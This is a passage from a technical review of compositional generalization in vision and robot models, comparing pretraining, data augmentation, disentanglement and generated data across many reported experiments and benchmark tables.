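Nobody can edit a new grasp into a recorded movement, but someone else may already have recorded that grasp. Large pretrained models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, which vary far more than the data one laboratory could gather, and users then adapt the models with small datasets. Data from elsewhere does help; demonstrations from earlier projects, for example, doubled the kitchen robot's success on unseen pairs. But web images also lack some combinations, and adapting a good model to a small dataset can teach it that dataset's shortcuts.

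### Gaps in the web's own grid

LAION-400M contains 400 million captioned web images, and researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on it. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* plots the LAION-400M captions as a grid of nouns against adjectives, with a mark wherever a caption contains both. Most cells are empty. Some pairs, such as "liquid seat", hardly make sense, but plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are also rare or absent. The grid probably understates what the images show, because the caption of a tiny seat may not mention its size. Still, more scraping alone is unlikely to fill the grid. A thousand nouns, each with any two of a thousand adjectives, make about 500 million combinations, which is more than the number of images in the collection.

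These gaps affect accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how strongly two concepts $a$ and $b$ go together in the captions by their pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p$ is the share of captions that mention the concept or the pair. It is zero if the concepts occur together as often as chance predicts. Dividing by the separate frequencies matters because rare pairs often consist of rare words, which a model may fail to recognise in any combination. CLIP was less accurate on pairs with low PMI. The researchers then took ordinary photographs and pasted in a small picture of an object that rarely accompanies the main one, which lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object by up to 10%.

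### Learning from two combinations per value

If a representation were exactly additive, two suitably chosen combinations per value would be enough to work out all the others. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* tests how close four frozen models come to this: a residual network trained on ImageNet labels, another trained without labels using DINO, and two larger vision transformers, one trained with DINOv2 and one with CLIP. The researchers estimated each value's vector from two combinations, then classified images of unseen combinations by comparing them with these vectors.

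All four models exceeded 90% accuracy at identifying the background in rendered pictures of animals. On each of the four datasets, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute. These attributes included colour, orientation and digit. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size, orientation and the identity of the animal. No model achieved perfect accuracy on every attribute, which an exactly additive representation would allow.

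More flexible classifiers, which don't depend on additivity, still improved as they trained on more combinations, so pretraining reduces the coverage a user needs but doesn't eliminate it.

### Must the attributes point in perpendicular directions?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked the reverse question. If classifiers trained on a fixed representation do generalise to every unseen combination, what must the representation look like? They set three requirements:

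- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some point in the representation space receives that answer.
- Transferability: a classifier trained on any permitted set of combinations is right on all of them.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same image the same probabilities.

The proof covers two-valued attributes and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The permitted training sets are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those with a base combination and one further combination per attribute (the L pattern from robot data collection). Under these conditions, the representation must be additive, and changing one attribute must move it in a direction perpendicular to the direction for any other attribute.

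A small example shows why additivity alone is not enough. Each of these two representations places four images in the plane.

| Representation | Red circle | Blue circle | Red square | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Slanted | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1) | (3.5, 1) |

Both representations are additive, because changing red to blue always adds (2, 0) and changing circle to square always adds another fixed vector. Suppose a colour classifier trains on everything except red squares. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which in both rows is the vertical line at 1. The red square is at 0 in the perpendicular representation, on the correct side, but at 1.5 in the slanted one, on the blue side. If blue squares are missing instead, the slanted representation gives the right answer, so success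 depends on which combination is missing. Some boundary classifies all four slanted points correctly, as the theorem about two combinations per value guarantees, but ordinary training doesn't find it when red squares are missing.

The result assumes perfect stability, but retraining on different data normally shifts the probabilities a little. The proof also keeps the representation fixed while the classifier changes, whereas CLIP's developers trained its image encoder once, on one dataset. It applies to models that compute each image's vector from the image alone, so it doesn't directly cover a model that processes an image together with a question.

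Uselis and colleagues then measured how close the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families come to this structure. (SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images and captions.) The sum of attribute vectors explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation between images, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different attributes had an average cosine of about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network and 0.83 in the slanted example above.

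Models with more additive representations were also more accurate on unseen combinations in all three datasets where the researchers measured both. The researchers trained the classifiers on a tenth of the combinations, and the correlation held for shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. Because this is a correlation between models, better pretraining may have improved both without one causing the other.

### One vector for the image or one for each object

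Additivity is a problem when an image contains several objects. If a model represents the image as the sum of the objects' attribute vectors, a red square and a blue circle give the same total as a blue square and a red circle. Keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object is called binding. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that the single summary vector of a pretrained vision transformer holds less than half of the binding information in a scene with several objects.

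Vision transformers also produce a vector for each small patch of the image, and object-centric methods compress these into a few vectors called slots, each meant to describe one object. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether slots help as coverage shrinks (*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*). They rendered scenes of three to six objects, each a combination of properties such as shape, size and material, and reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing. They then trained transformers of two sizes to answer questions about the scenes from either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or seven slots computed from them. The table gives the transformers' accuracy on scenes of reserved objects in CLEVRTex, which has 192 possible objects.

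| Possible objects in training | Patches, 2 layers (%) | Slots, 2 layers (%) | Patches, 5 layers (%) | Slots, 5 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

On CLEVRTex, the dataset most favourable to slots, slots helped the small transformer at every level of coverage. With the large transformer, patches were better at high coverage and there was no difference at 20%. On the other two datasets, using slots instead of patches changed the small transformer's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, and the large one's by between −3.5 and +0.4.

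Slots also save computation. On a dataset of rendered vehicles, patches needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best accuracy reached with slots. With three times as much, they finished 3.5 points ahead. The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. Nearly all models trained on about 16,000 images at the highest level of coverage matched or beat those trained on 40,000 at the middle level.

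Kapl and colleagues also gave the transformer the true properties of every object instead of an image. After training on 80% of the possible CLEVRTex objects, it was almost perfect on the objects held out of training, but after training on 20% it struggled to reach 80% accuracy. A better image representation alone cannot remove this error, because the part of the network that answers the questions learns the wrong rule even from perfect inputs.

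### Fine-tuning on a grid with holes

Most users don't keep a pretrained model frozen. They fine-tune it, which means continuing to train all its weights on their own data. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, built CG-Bench to measure what this does to missing pairs of class and domain:

- OfficeHome has 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs.
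- DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles.
- iWildCam has 182 animal classes, with the cameras regrouped into six settings, such as forest in colour or savanna in greyscale.
- FMoW has 62 types of building or land use in satellite images from five world regions.

Each cell of the table gives CLIP's accuracy on seen pairs, then on unseen pairs, in percent. In OfficeHome and DomainNet, the unseen pairs are the 20% on which CLIP did worst before any fine-tuning. In iWildCam, they are pairs with at most 20 training images, so some are rare rather than unseen. For FMoW, the second score is accuracy in the worst region, on images taken in later years.

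| Dataset | No further training, matching images to class names | New final layer only | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, weights averaged | Feature alignment | Feature alignment, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 89.2 / 50.3 | 90.9 / 41.0 | 94.3 / 51.0 | 93.7 / 52.5 | 94.0 / 54.3 | 93.1 / 56.9 |
| DomainNet | 61.7 / 6.6 | 72.7 / 4.7 | 82.0 / 7.5 | 76.4 / 8.7 | 81.6 / 7.3 | 76.5 / 9.2 |
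| iWildCam | 13.7 / 6.9 | 72.5 / 14.4 | 74.5 / 16.5 | 67.0 / 13.7 | 74.0 / 18.3 | 74.6 / 19.7 |
| FMoW | 20.4 / 18.8 | 37.7 / 27.6 | 65.8 / 38.7 | 49.5 / 40.6 | 65.3 / 41.6 | 53.5 / 36.6 |

The gap between the two scores in a cell partly reflects how Wang and colleagues chose the unseen pairs. On OfficeHome it was already 39 points before any training, so the changes between columns are more informative. Fine-tuning on DomainNet added 20 points on seen pairs but only 0.9 on unseen ones. On OfficeHome, training just a new final layer lowered unseen accuracy by 9 points, so a user with such data would have done better to keep the original model. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, a standard technique, gave mixed results.

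Compositional feature alignment, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to give the representation perpendicular directions for class and domain:

1. Keep the pretrained network frozen and train two linear layers on its output, one to predict the class and one to predict the domain. Require every weight vector in one layer to be perpendicular to every weight vector in the other.
2. Freeze both layers and fine-tune the rest of the network, so that its representations move into line with them.

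Wang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model where training can place each image's representation freely, the second step splits each representation into a class part and a domain part that lie in perpendicular subspaces. The proof covers only training images, and they point out that images of unseen class-domain pairs may not follow the same structure.

With CLIP, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on unseen pairs by 3.3 points on OfficeHome, but not on DomainNet. With DINOv2, it reached 39.2% on OfficeHome's unseen pairs, hardly better than fine-tuning (38.6%) and slightly worse than training only a new final layer (40.0%). The proof may not explain the gains. In practice, the second step used only the class error, and letting the two layers train during that step made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the final layer that the first step produces.

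The method needs few domain labels. On OfficeHome, its accuracy on unseen combinations was 53.4% with a tenth of those labels and 52.0% when CLIP predicted all the labels, compared with 51.0% for fine-tuning.

### Robots facing two changes at once

Robot networks that follow instructions usually start from a pretrained vision-language model. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one such network, OpenVLA-OFT, in a simulator. It succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks. They then changed one or two aspects of the scene, such as the camera's position or the arm's starting pose, and ran 2,000 trials for each case.

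If two changes acted independently, each would cut success by the same factor whether or not the other was present. Moving the camera lowered success from 97.1% to 57.3%, and changing the background lowered it to 85.8%. Both changes together would then give $57.3\times85.8/97.1$, or about 51%, but the measured success was 37.7%.

| Changes | Expected if independent (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
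| Background and camera | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and image noise | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Lighting and camera | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Camera and starting pose | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| Lighting and starting pose | 33.1 | 29.7 |

Measured success was below the predicted rate for all 15 pairs, by 3 to 13 points, and Fei and colleagues found the interaction statistically significant for 12 of them. Many of the changes were new to the robot even on their own, so the test measures the combined effect of unfamiliar values more than the robot's ability to recombine familiar ones. The result implies that testing one change at a time overestimates how reliable a robot will be where several things differ.

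Fei and colleagues made more than 20,000 varied demonstrations by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the replays that still worked. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations raised average success under single changes from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% for camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% for a new starting pose, which the demonstrations didn't vary.

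Newer robot networks still fail when familiar elements change places. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one element of a trained task at a time and ran 200 trials for each kind of change.

| Robot network | Trained tasks (%) | New destination (%) | New target object (%) | New scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
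| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

The networks often reached for the wrong object but could still grasp the right one. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks where the predicted movement leads. If the target is wrong, the program moves the hand to a suitable position near the right object and then returns control to the unchanged network. This raised success on recombined tasks by up to 56.8 points in simulation and 75 points on a real robot. The method requires a separate module to locate the objects.

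### Vision-language models and familiar answers

Models that answer questions about images can rely on what is common in their training data instead of what the image shows. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares answers on ordinary images with answers on edited images that contradict a familiar pairing. The two commercial models in the table date from 2025.

| Subject | GPT-5, original (%) | GPT-5, edited (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, original (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, edited (%) |
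|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 97.1 | 57.7 | 88.8 | 62.3 |
| Counting | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.1 | 19.5 |
| Fashion | 67.8 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
| Industry | 72.6 | 85.1 | 77.7 | 67.3 |
| Medicine | 60.8 | 31.5 | 47.6 | 41.5 |

GPT-5 gave the familiar but wrong number in 84.5% of its answers on the edited counting images. A larger model didn't reliably help. On edited images, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version for the presence of objects (74.4% against 31.9%), but slightly less accurate for counting (13.0% against 14.8%).

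Some failures on complex scenes begin with a failure to recognise single attributes. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell a true caption from one with a single wrong word. Each caption was either a full description of a photograph or a short sentence about one part of it. An early CLIP model scored 69.5% on the short sentences, where guessing gives 50%, and lost only about 2% of that score on the full captions, so its main weakness was recognising the parts. Four generative models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, recognised the parts much better and also lost little on the full captions. In all the model families, accuracy on objects fell as a caption mentioned more objects, while extra attributes or relations did little harm. The photographs showed ordinary scenes, so these results are more about descriptions with many parts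 than about unseen combinations.

How well a pretrained image generator can supply missing pictures also depends on the attribute. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Google's Gemini to make images that contradict familiar patterns, then rejected the unusable ones. It kept about 90% of the images with an unusual colour or shape, 51% of those with an unusual direction, 38% of those with an unusual spatial relation and 36% of those with an unusual count. Some rejected images were merely ambiguous or of poor quality, so these figures don't measure the generator's bias alone. At a 36% acceptance rate, someone who needs images with unusual counts would have to make and check nearly three for each usable one.

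## How do the three remedies compare in accuracy and cost?

Most of the gains in the earlier sections can't be compared directly, because each experiment tried one remedy on its own data with its own starting network. A few studies have run several remedies on the same task. In those on images, pretraining and augmentation usually did best and disentanglement added little. Disentanglement succeeded most clearly in a study of radio signals, which used the separated parts to make new training data.

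### Nineteen methods on the same images

Wiles and colleagues took two attributes from each of six datasets, used one as the label, and built three kinds of training set. In the first kind, the two attributes were perfectly correlated except in $N$ extra images drawn evenly from all combinations of the two attributes. In the other two kinds, some values of the second attribute were scarce or missing. The test images covered all combinations evenly.

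When $N$ is small, the correlated sets are missing many combinations. The version of dSprites in this study has three shapes and three colours, so six of the nine combinations break the correlation. If $N=10$, each of the six has no images with probability $(8/9)^{10}\approx0.31$, so about two are missing on average. On MPI3D, with six shapes and six colours, about 23 of the 30 combinations that break the correlation are missing.

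The baseline was a residual network that already sampled rare combinations more often, so the gains below come on top of reweighting.

| Method | Attributes correlated | Some values scarce | Some values missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned image editing (CycleGAN) | Best | Some gain | Consistently good |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | Consistent gain | Best | Among the best |
| Random crops and colour changes | Consistent gain | Some gain | Among the best |
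| Penalties that hide the second attribute | Little gain | Some gain for most | Good for one of them, DANN |
| Extra weight on examples the network gets wrong | No consistent gain | No consistent gain | No consistent gain |
| β-VAE | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |

CycleGAN is a generator that learns to change one attribute of an image and leave the rest alone. It is trained to produce realistic images in which a classifier recognises the requested value, and to recover the original image when the value is changed back. The trained generator then gave each training image a random value of the second attribute, so a dataset in which every square was red became one with squares in every colour.

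Two design choices favour editing over disentanglement. In three of the six datasets the second attribute was colour, which is the easiest to edit. The only disentanglement method tested was a β-VAE, which learns without labels. The researchers froze its encoder and trained a small classifier on the code. A β-VAE tends to mix correlated attributes, so its poor performance is little evidence about methods that use attribute labels.

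The ranking also changed from dataset to dataset. Pretraining did best on the synthetic images, but augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17. In a later study, varying only the colours of the two tissue dyes helped there. On dSprites, every method scored almost perfectly when colour was the label and a shape was held out, but scores differed between methods when shape was the label and a colour was held out.

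### What later comparisons changed

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison of 26 methods, with more than 100,000 models. Several attributes could shift at once, and in the correlated training sets 1% of the images broke the correlation. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all the shifts. The controlled datasets are three sets of rendered or staged objects plus photographs of faces and clothes, and the real-world datasets are wildlife, satellite and tumour images.

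| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| RandAugment (random edits) | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment (edits chosen by a search) | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| L2D (learned style changes) | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| GroupDRO (reweighting) | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
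| IRM (invariance penalty) | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| Vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |

On the controlled datasets, pretraining raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 19 points, AutoAugment raised it by 7, and the two together raised it by 23. On the real-world images, AutoAugment lowered accuracy by almost 2 points when training started from scratch and raised it by nearly 9 when the network was pretrained. Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that simple augmentation is the best method overall holds on the real-world images only with pretraining, and even then a plain vision transformer did slightly better.

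The main conclusions of 2021 still held. Pretraining and simple edits gave most of the gain, and more elaborate methods gave little. Correlated attributes were the hardest shift, and also making some values scarce or missing hardly lowered accuracy further.

Jeon and colleagues added seven vision-language models, dating from 2024 or earlier, to the comparison and asked them to name the label without further training. The models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets, slightly better than a pretrained ResNet-18, but only 32.2% on the real-world ones. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers reported results for the best prompt wording on each dataset. Changing the wording raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on dSprites from 49% to 86%.

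Neither comparison included a method that uses labels to separate attributes, and Jeon and colleagues tested no disentanglement method at all. It is still unknown how a label-based method would rank against augmentation on these datasets.

### One module for each corruption

*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of training on a task designed to test recombination. The researchers damaged images in six ways: lower contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. Networks trained on clean images and images with one kind of damage, then had to classify images with two to six kinds applied in sequence. Order matters, so there are 1,950 possible sequences, and the researchers tested 160 of them. The training set follows the L pattern from robot data collection, with a base case plus one change at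 a time.

Ordinary training on all seven sets together amounts to augmentation with single corruptions. The second approach added a penalty for invariance, which pulls together the representations of the same photograph under different damage. For versions $r$ and $s$ of image $i$, with representations $z_r^i$ and $z_s^i$, the penalty is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^i,z_s^i)/\tau)}{\sum_{d}\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^i,z_d^k)/\tau)},$$

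where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all versions $d$ of all other images $k$ in the batch. The penalty is low when the two versions of one image are closer to each other than to other images.

The third approach was modular:

1. Train a network on clean images and freeze it.
2. For each kind of damage, train a small extra module that turns the frozen network's representation of a damaged image into its representation of the clean one.
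3. Try the module between different layers for five epochs (passes through the data) and keep the position with the best accuracy on familiar damage.
4. For an image with several kinds of damage, apply the corresponding modules one after another.

All three approaches were nearly as accurate on images with one kind of damage as on clean images, but their accuracy fell as more kinds were combined. With five or six kinds, ordinary training and the invariance penalty rarely did better than guessing, and the penalty improved only slightly on ordinary training. The modular network did best in nearly every comparison, on handwritten characters, small colour photographs and faces.

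On the characters, Mason and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between how similarly each neuron responded to the different single corruptions and the network's accuracy on combined ones. A network can become invariant to blur and to noise separately without becoming invariant to their combination, because its responses to clean, blurred and noisy images don't determine its response to images with both corruptions.

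Unlike the other two approaches, however, the modular network was given the types of corruption in each test image so that it could apply the right modules. Its results also varied much more between training runs, mainly because the best position for a module on single corruptions was not always the best one for combinations. The researchers chose the run they displayed because it was instructive, and in another run the modular network did substantially worse on faces. Both the invariance penalty and the modules also need clean and corrupted versions of the same photograph, which real collections rarely provide.

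### Swapping the background of a radio signal

Small manufacturing differences leave a mark on every signal a radio transmitter sends. A receiver can use this radio fingerprint to check a device's identity, but the channel (the signal's path through the room, including reflections) also affects the signal. If each device transmits from only one place during training, a network can't separate the fingerprint from the channel's effects. *Disentangled Representation Learning for RF Fingerprint Extraction under Unknown Channel Statistics* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combines disentanglement and augmentation to solve this problem.

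The system has three networks. The extractor $F$ turns a signal $x$ into a fingerprint $z$. The background network $Q$ turns $x$ into a signal $\bar x$ that should contain everything except the device's mark. The generator $G$ builds a signal $\hat x$ from a fingerprint and a background. Training alternates between two steps.

1. Hold $F$ fixed and train $Q$ and $G$. The background network minimises $\|x-\bar x\|^2+\alpha I^2$, where $I$ measures how much $F$ can still tell about the device from $\bar x$. The generator minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2+\beta\|F(x)-F(\hat x)\|^2$, so the rebuilt signal must match the original in both its waveform and its fingerprint.
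2. Hold $Q$ and $G$ fixed. Combine the fingerprint of device $i$ with the background of device $j$, and train $F$ to recognise device $i$ in both the real signal and the synthetic one.

Real and synthetic signals had equal weight in the second step. Training became unstable when the synthetic signals had much more than half the weight.

The researchers trained on 45 ZigBee devices, a type common in household sensors, all recorded in one position in 2016. The familiar test used the same devices in the same position after more than 18 months of continuous operation. The hardest test used five new devices in three new positions in 2018. The system decided whether two signals came from the same device by comparing the angle between their fingerprints with a threshold. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The table gives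 its average over ten training runs.

| Training | Familiar devices and position (%) | New devices, three new positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.75 | 15.39 |
| Added noise | 2.85 | 9.36 |
| Random filters that imitate a channel | 3.19 | 12.23 |
| Full method with swapped backgrounds | 2.39 | 4.79 |
| Same, without swapping | 6.94 | 13.39 |
| Same, without rescaling fingerprints to equal length | 4.22 | 9.34 |

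Swapping cut the error of plain training by more than two thirds without reducing accuracy on familiar data. Without swapping, the system still split each signal into two parts and rebuilt it, but the error was almost as high as with plain training and varied widely between runs. Most of the gain therefore came from recombining the parts. Removing the rescaling step nearly doubled the error.

The advantage appeared mainly when the system had to match a device across positions. When all test recordings came from one new position, random filters did as well as swapping, with an error of 3.17%. The advantage also shrank as more noise was added, until the full method performed only as well as plain noise augmentation.

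Both the devices and the channels were new, so this was not a pure test of unseen combinations. With five devices, there were also only ten pairs to confuse. Swapping helped, which is surprising because the training recordings differed only slightly in the angle and placement of antennas and contained none of the strong reflections of the test positions. The synthetic signals could only teach the extractor to ignore whatever varied between recordings, without showing it what those reflections look like. The penalty $I$ also has the weakness of the independence penalties discussed earlier. If only one device was recorded at a certain angle, the angle identifies the device, and $Q$ must erase the angle from the background.

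Later work on radio fingerprints has mostly built its synthetic signals from knowledge of how channels behave. *DeepCRF* (2024) removes noise from WiFi measurements, then imposes many artificial channels on them in a way meant to preserve the device's fingerprint. In *Residual Channel Boosts Contrastive Learning for Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2024), Pan, Chen and colleagues estimate the channel in two standard ways and cancel it. Each estimate leaves a different remainder, which gives two versions of the same signal for training. They then fine-tune on 1% of the samples from the new environment, so their method needs a little collected data, whereas Xie and colleagues used none. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) treats the receiver as a further attribute to remove, and compares methods that start from a signal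 representation designed to cancel the channel. These studies changed the devices, signals and method together, so they do not replicate the 2022 result. However, they all indicate that a network trained on raw signals from a few channels needs this kind of help.

### Is augmentation a form of disentanglement?

Batra and Sukhatme (2025) argue in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* that disentanglement and data augmentation have the same aim. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take. Some things that vary in the camera image matter for the task, such as the angle of a pole, and others do not, such as the colour of the sky. Augmentation randomly changes the irrelevant ones and trains the agent to expect the same reward regardless.

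Their theorem concerns an agent for which this has worked perfectly. Let $\hat s_i$ be the agent's internal estimate of a relevant source and $\hat s_j$ its estimate of an irrelevant one. Then, for every dimension $z_k$ of the representation,

$$\mathrm{cov}(\hat s_i,\hat s_j\mid z_k)=0.$$

The representation must either keep relevant and irrelevant sources in different dimensions or contain nothing about the irrelevant ones. Batra and Sukhatme call this weak disentanglement, because the relevant sources may still be mixed with each other.

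Disturbing an irrelevant source need not disturb the estimate of a relevant one that shares a dimension with it, although the proof assumes that it would. Suppose the first dimension is $z_1=\text{angle}+\text{brightness}$ and the second is $z_2=\text{brightness}$. An agent that uses $z_1-z_2$ ignores brightness, even though $z_1$ mixes it with the angle. Successful augmentation therefore guarantees only that the later layers can cancel the irrelevant source, much as a linear classifier can undo a thorough mixing of attributes.

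Batra and Sukhatme say that teaching an agent to ignore irrelevant sources of variation by augmentation requires data for every variation of them, whereas a disentangled representation would get the same result from the original data. Their method, ALDA, gives each of twelve latent numbers its own list of twelve permitted values. When an unfamiliar image produces an unfamiliar number, the network replaces it with the nearest permitted value and leaves the other eleven numbers alone. An odd background colour should then turn into a familiar one without changing the angle of the pole.

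The ALDA experiments trained agents on four simulated control tasks with plain images, then tested them with extreme colours, or with a shaking camera and a random video in the background. ALDA beat every method that did not use augmentation. It came close to SVEA on some tasks but did not beat it. SVEA trains on images overlaid with photographs from a collection of more than a million. When SVEA trained with mild colour changes instead, ALDA did better on extreme colours and equally well on the shaking-camera test. How well augmentation worked therefore depended on whether the edited images resembled the test images.

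It is less clear that disentanglement produced ALDA's result. A similar method that separates the sources but has no lists of permitted values started well on the new scenes, then got steadily worse during training. Mapping odd values back to familiar ones seems to account for much of the result, and it can only help where the new scene differs in a way that doesn't matter to the task. The tests also used new colours and new videos, which are unseen values, so they don't show how the agent would handle a familiar colour on a familiar robot when the two had never occurred together.

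### How many real examples is an augmentation worth?

A team with a budget needs to know how much collecting an augmentation can replace. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured this on small colour photographs. They trained networks on sets of different sizes, with and without augmentation, and fitted a curve of the form $f(x)=ax^{-c}+b$ to the accuracy at $x$ images. The value of an augmentation at $x$ images is

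$$v(x)=f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big)-x,$$

where $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation. The formula asks how many images an ordinary network would need to match the augmented one, and subtracts the images that both already have.

With 50,000 training images, TrivialAug, which applies one random edit from a list of 14 plus flips and crops, helped about as much as adding 100,000 images. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, because the edited images don't look quite like real ones and a large real set already has the variety they add. Mirroring alone gave a smaller benefit at first but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. Wiles and colleagues found that simple augmentation did badly when they shrank their training sets, so the gains at small sizes may not carry over to sets with strong shifts or very few images.

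The number of extra images needed to match an augmentation changes completely when the test images differ from the training images. On photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, the stronger augmentations improved accuracy more than any number of extra undamaged photographs would. In the formula, $f_{\text{aug}}(x)$ lies above $b$, the ceiling that the ordinary curve approaches, so no number of ordinary images can reach it. Unseen combinations are similar. In the experiments of Uselis and colleagues, more images of familiar combinations did not close the gap, so no number of them can match an augmentation that really supplies a missing combination.

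Generated images have a more ordinary price. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) fits the number of generated images $n_{\text{syn}}$ that raise accuracy as much as $n_{\text{real}}$ extra real ones, starting from $n_{\text{base}}$ real images. For a vision transformer on 100 classes of ImageNet, the fit has the form

$$\frac{n_{\text{syn}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\approx a^{\,n_{\text{base}}/13{,}000}\Big(b^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n_{\text{base}}}-1\Big),$$

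with $a=0.97$ and $b=38.45$ for a generator trained only on the classifier's own images, and $a=1.48$ and $b=2.16$ for one that has learned from outside data. With 13,000 base images, this gives the following prices.

| Extra real images to replace | Generated images per real one, own data only | Generated images per real one, outside data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 6,500 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
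| 13,000 | 36.3 | 1.7 |

A generator without outside data quickly becomes expensive, because it can only rearrange what the 13,000 images contain. Outside data make generated images almost as good as real ones, but using the real images that trained the generator may be more cost-effective. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with real images retrieved from its training data. The retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on every task, partly because the generated ones had visual flaws and wrong details.

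Generated images work less well as replacements for real images than as additions to them. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) replaced increasing shares of real embryo photographs with generated ones of the same grade. With 40% replaced, accuracy did not fall significantly in three of the six combinations of grading task and generator setting. Beyond 60%, it fell significantly in all six.

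In robotics, the cost of data augmentation depends on the quality of the generated movements. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new scenes and replaying them in simulation. Networks trained on the generated demonstrations compared well with networks trained on additional human ones. The method keeps only replays that succeed, so the new data are biased towards what the robot could already do.

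*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) matched synthetic and human demonstrations in number, starting scenes and training budget. The robot succeeded in 56.7% of trials after training with the synthetic demonstrations and 97.7% after training with the human ones. Lack of variety does not seem to explain the gap, since the two kinds were equally varied on the one set of tasks where the researchers measured variety. The synthetic movements were jerkier and harder for the pretrained network to predict.

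Adding synthetic data to existing demonstrations works better. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that training on simulated and real demonstrations together improved performance on real robots by an average of 38%, even where the simulation looked noticeably different from the real setting. In a simulated test, *DreamGen* (2025) added generated robot videos to 720, 2,400 or 7,200 simulated demonstrations. Success rose by about the same amount each time the number of generated videos doubled, so each further gain took twice as many additional videos as the last.

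### What each remedy costs

The next table compares the three remedies. Each figure comes from one experiment and may not carry over to another task.

| Remedy | Attribute labels | New real data | Parameters and computation | What someone must know | Effect on familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty within each value | Some for every attribute (513 of 10,260 faces were enough) | None, but the data must contain exceptions to the correlation | A second network during training | Which correlations will not last | Error on common faces doubled to 9% |
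| Swapping backgrounds | Device only | None | Two extra networks during training, none in use | That everything except the device's mark is background | Error 2.4% instead of 2.8% |
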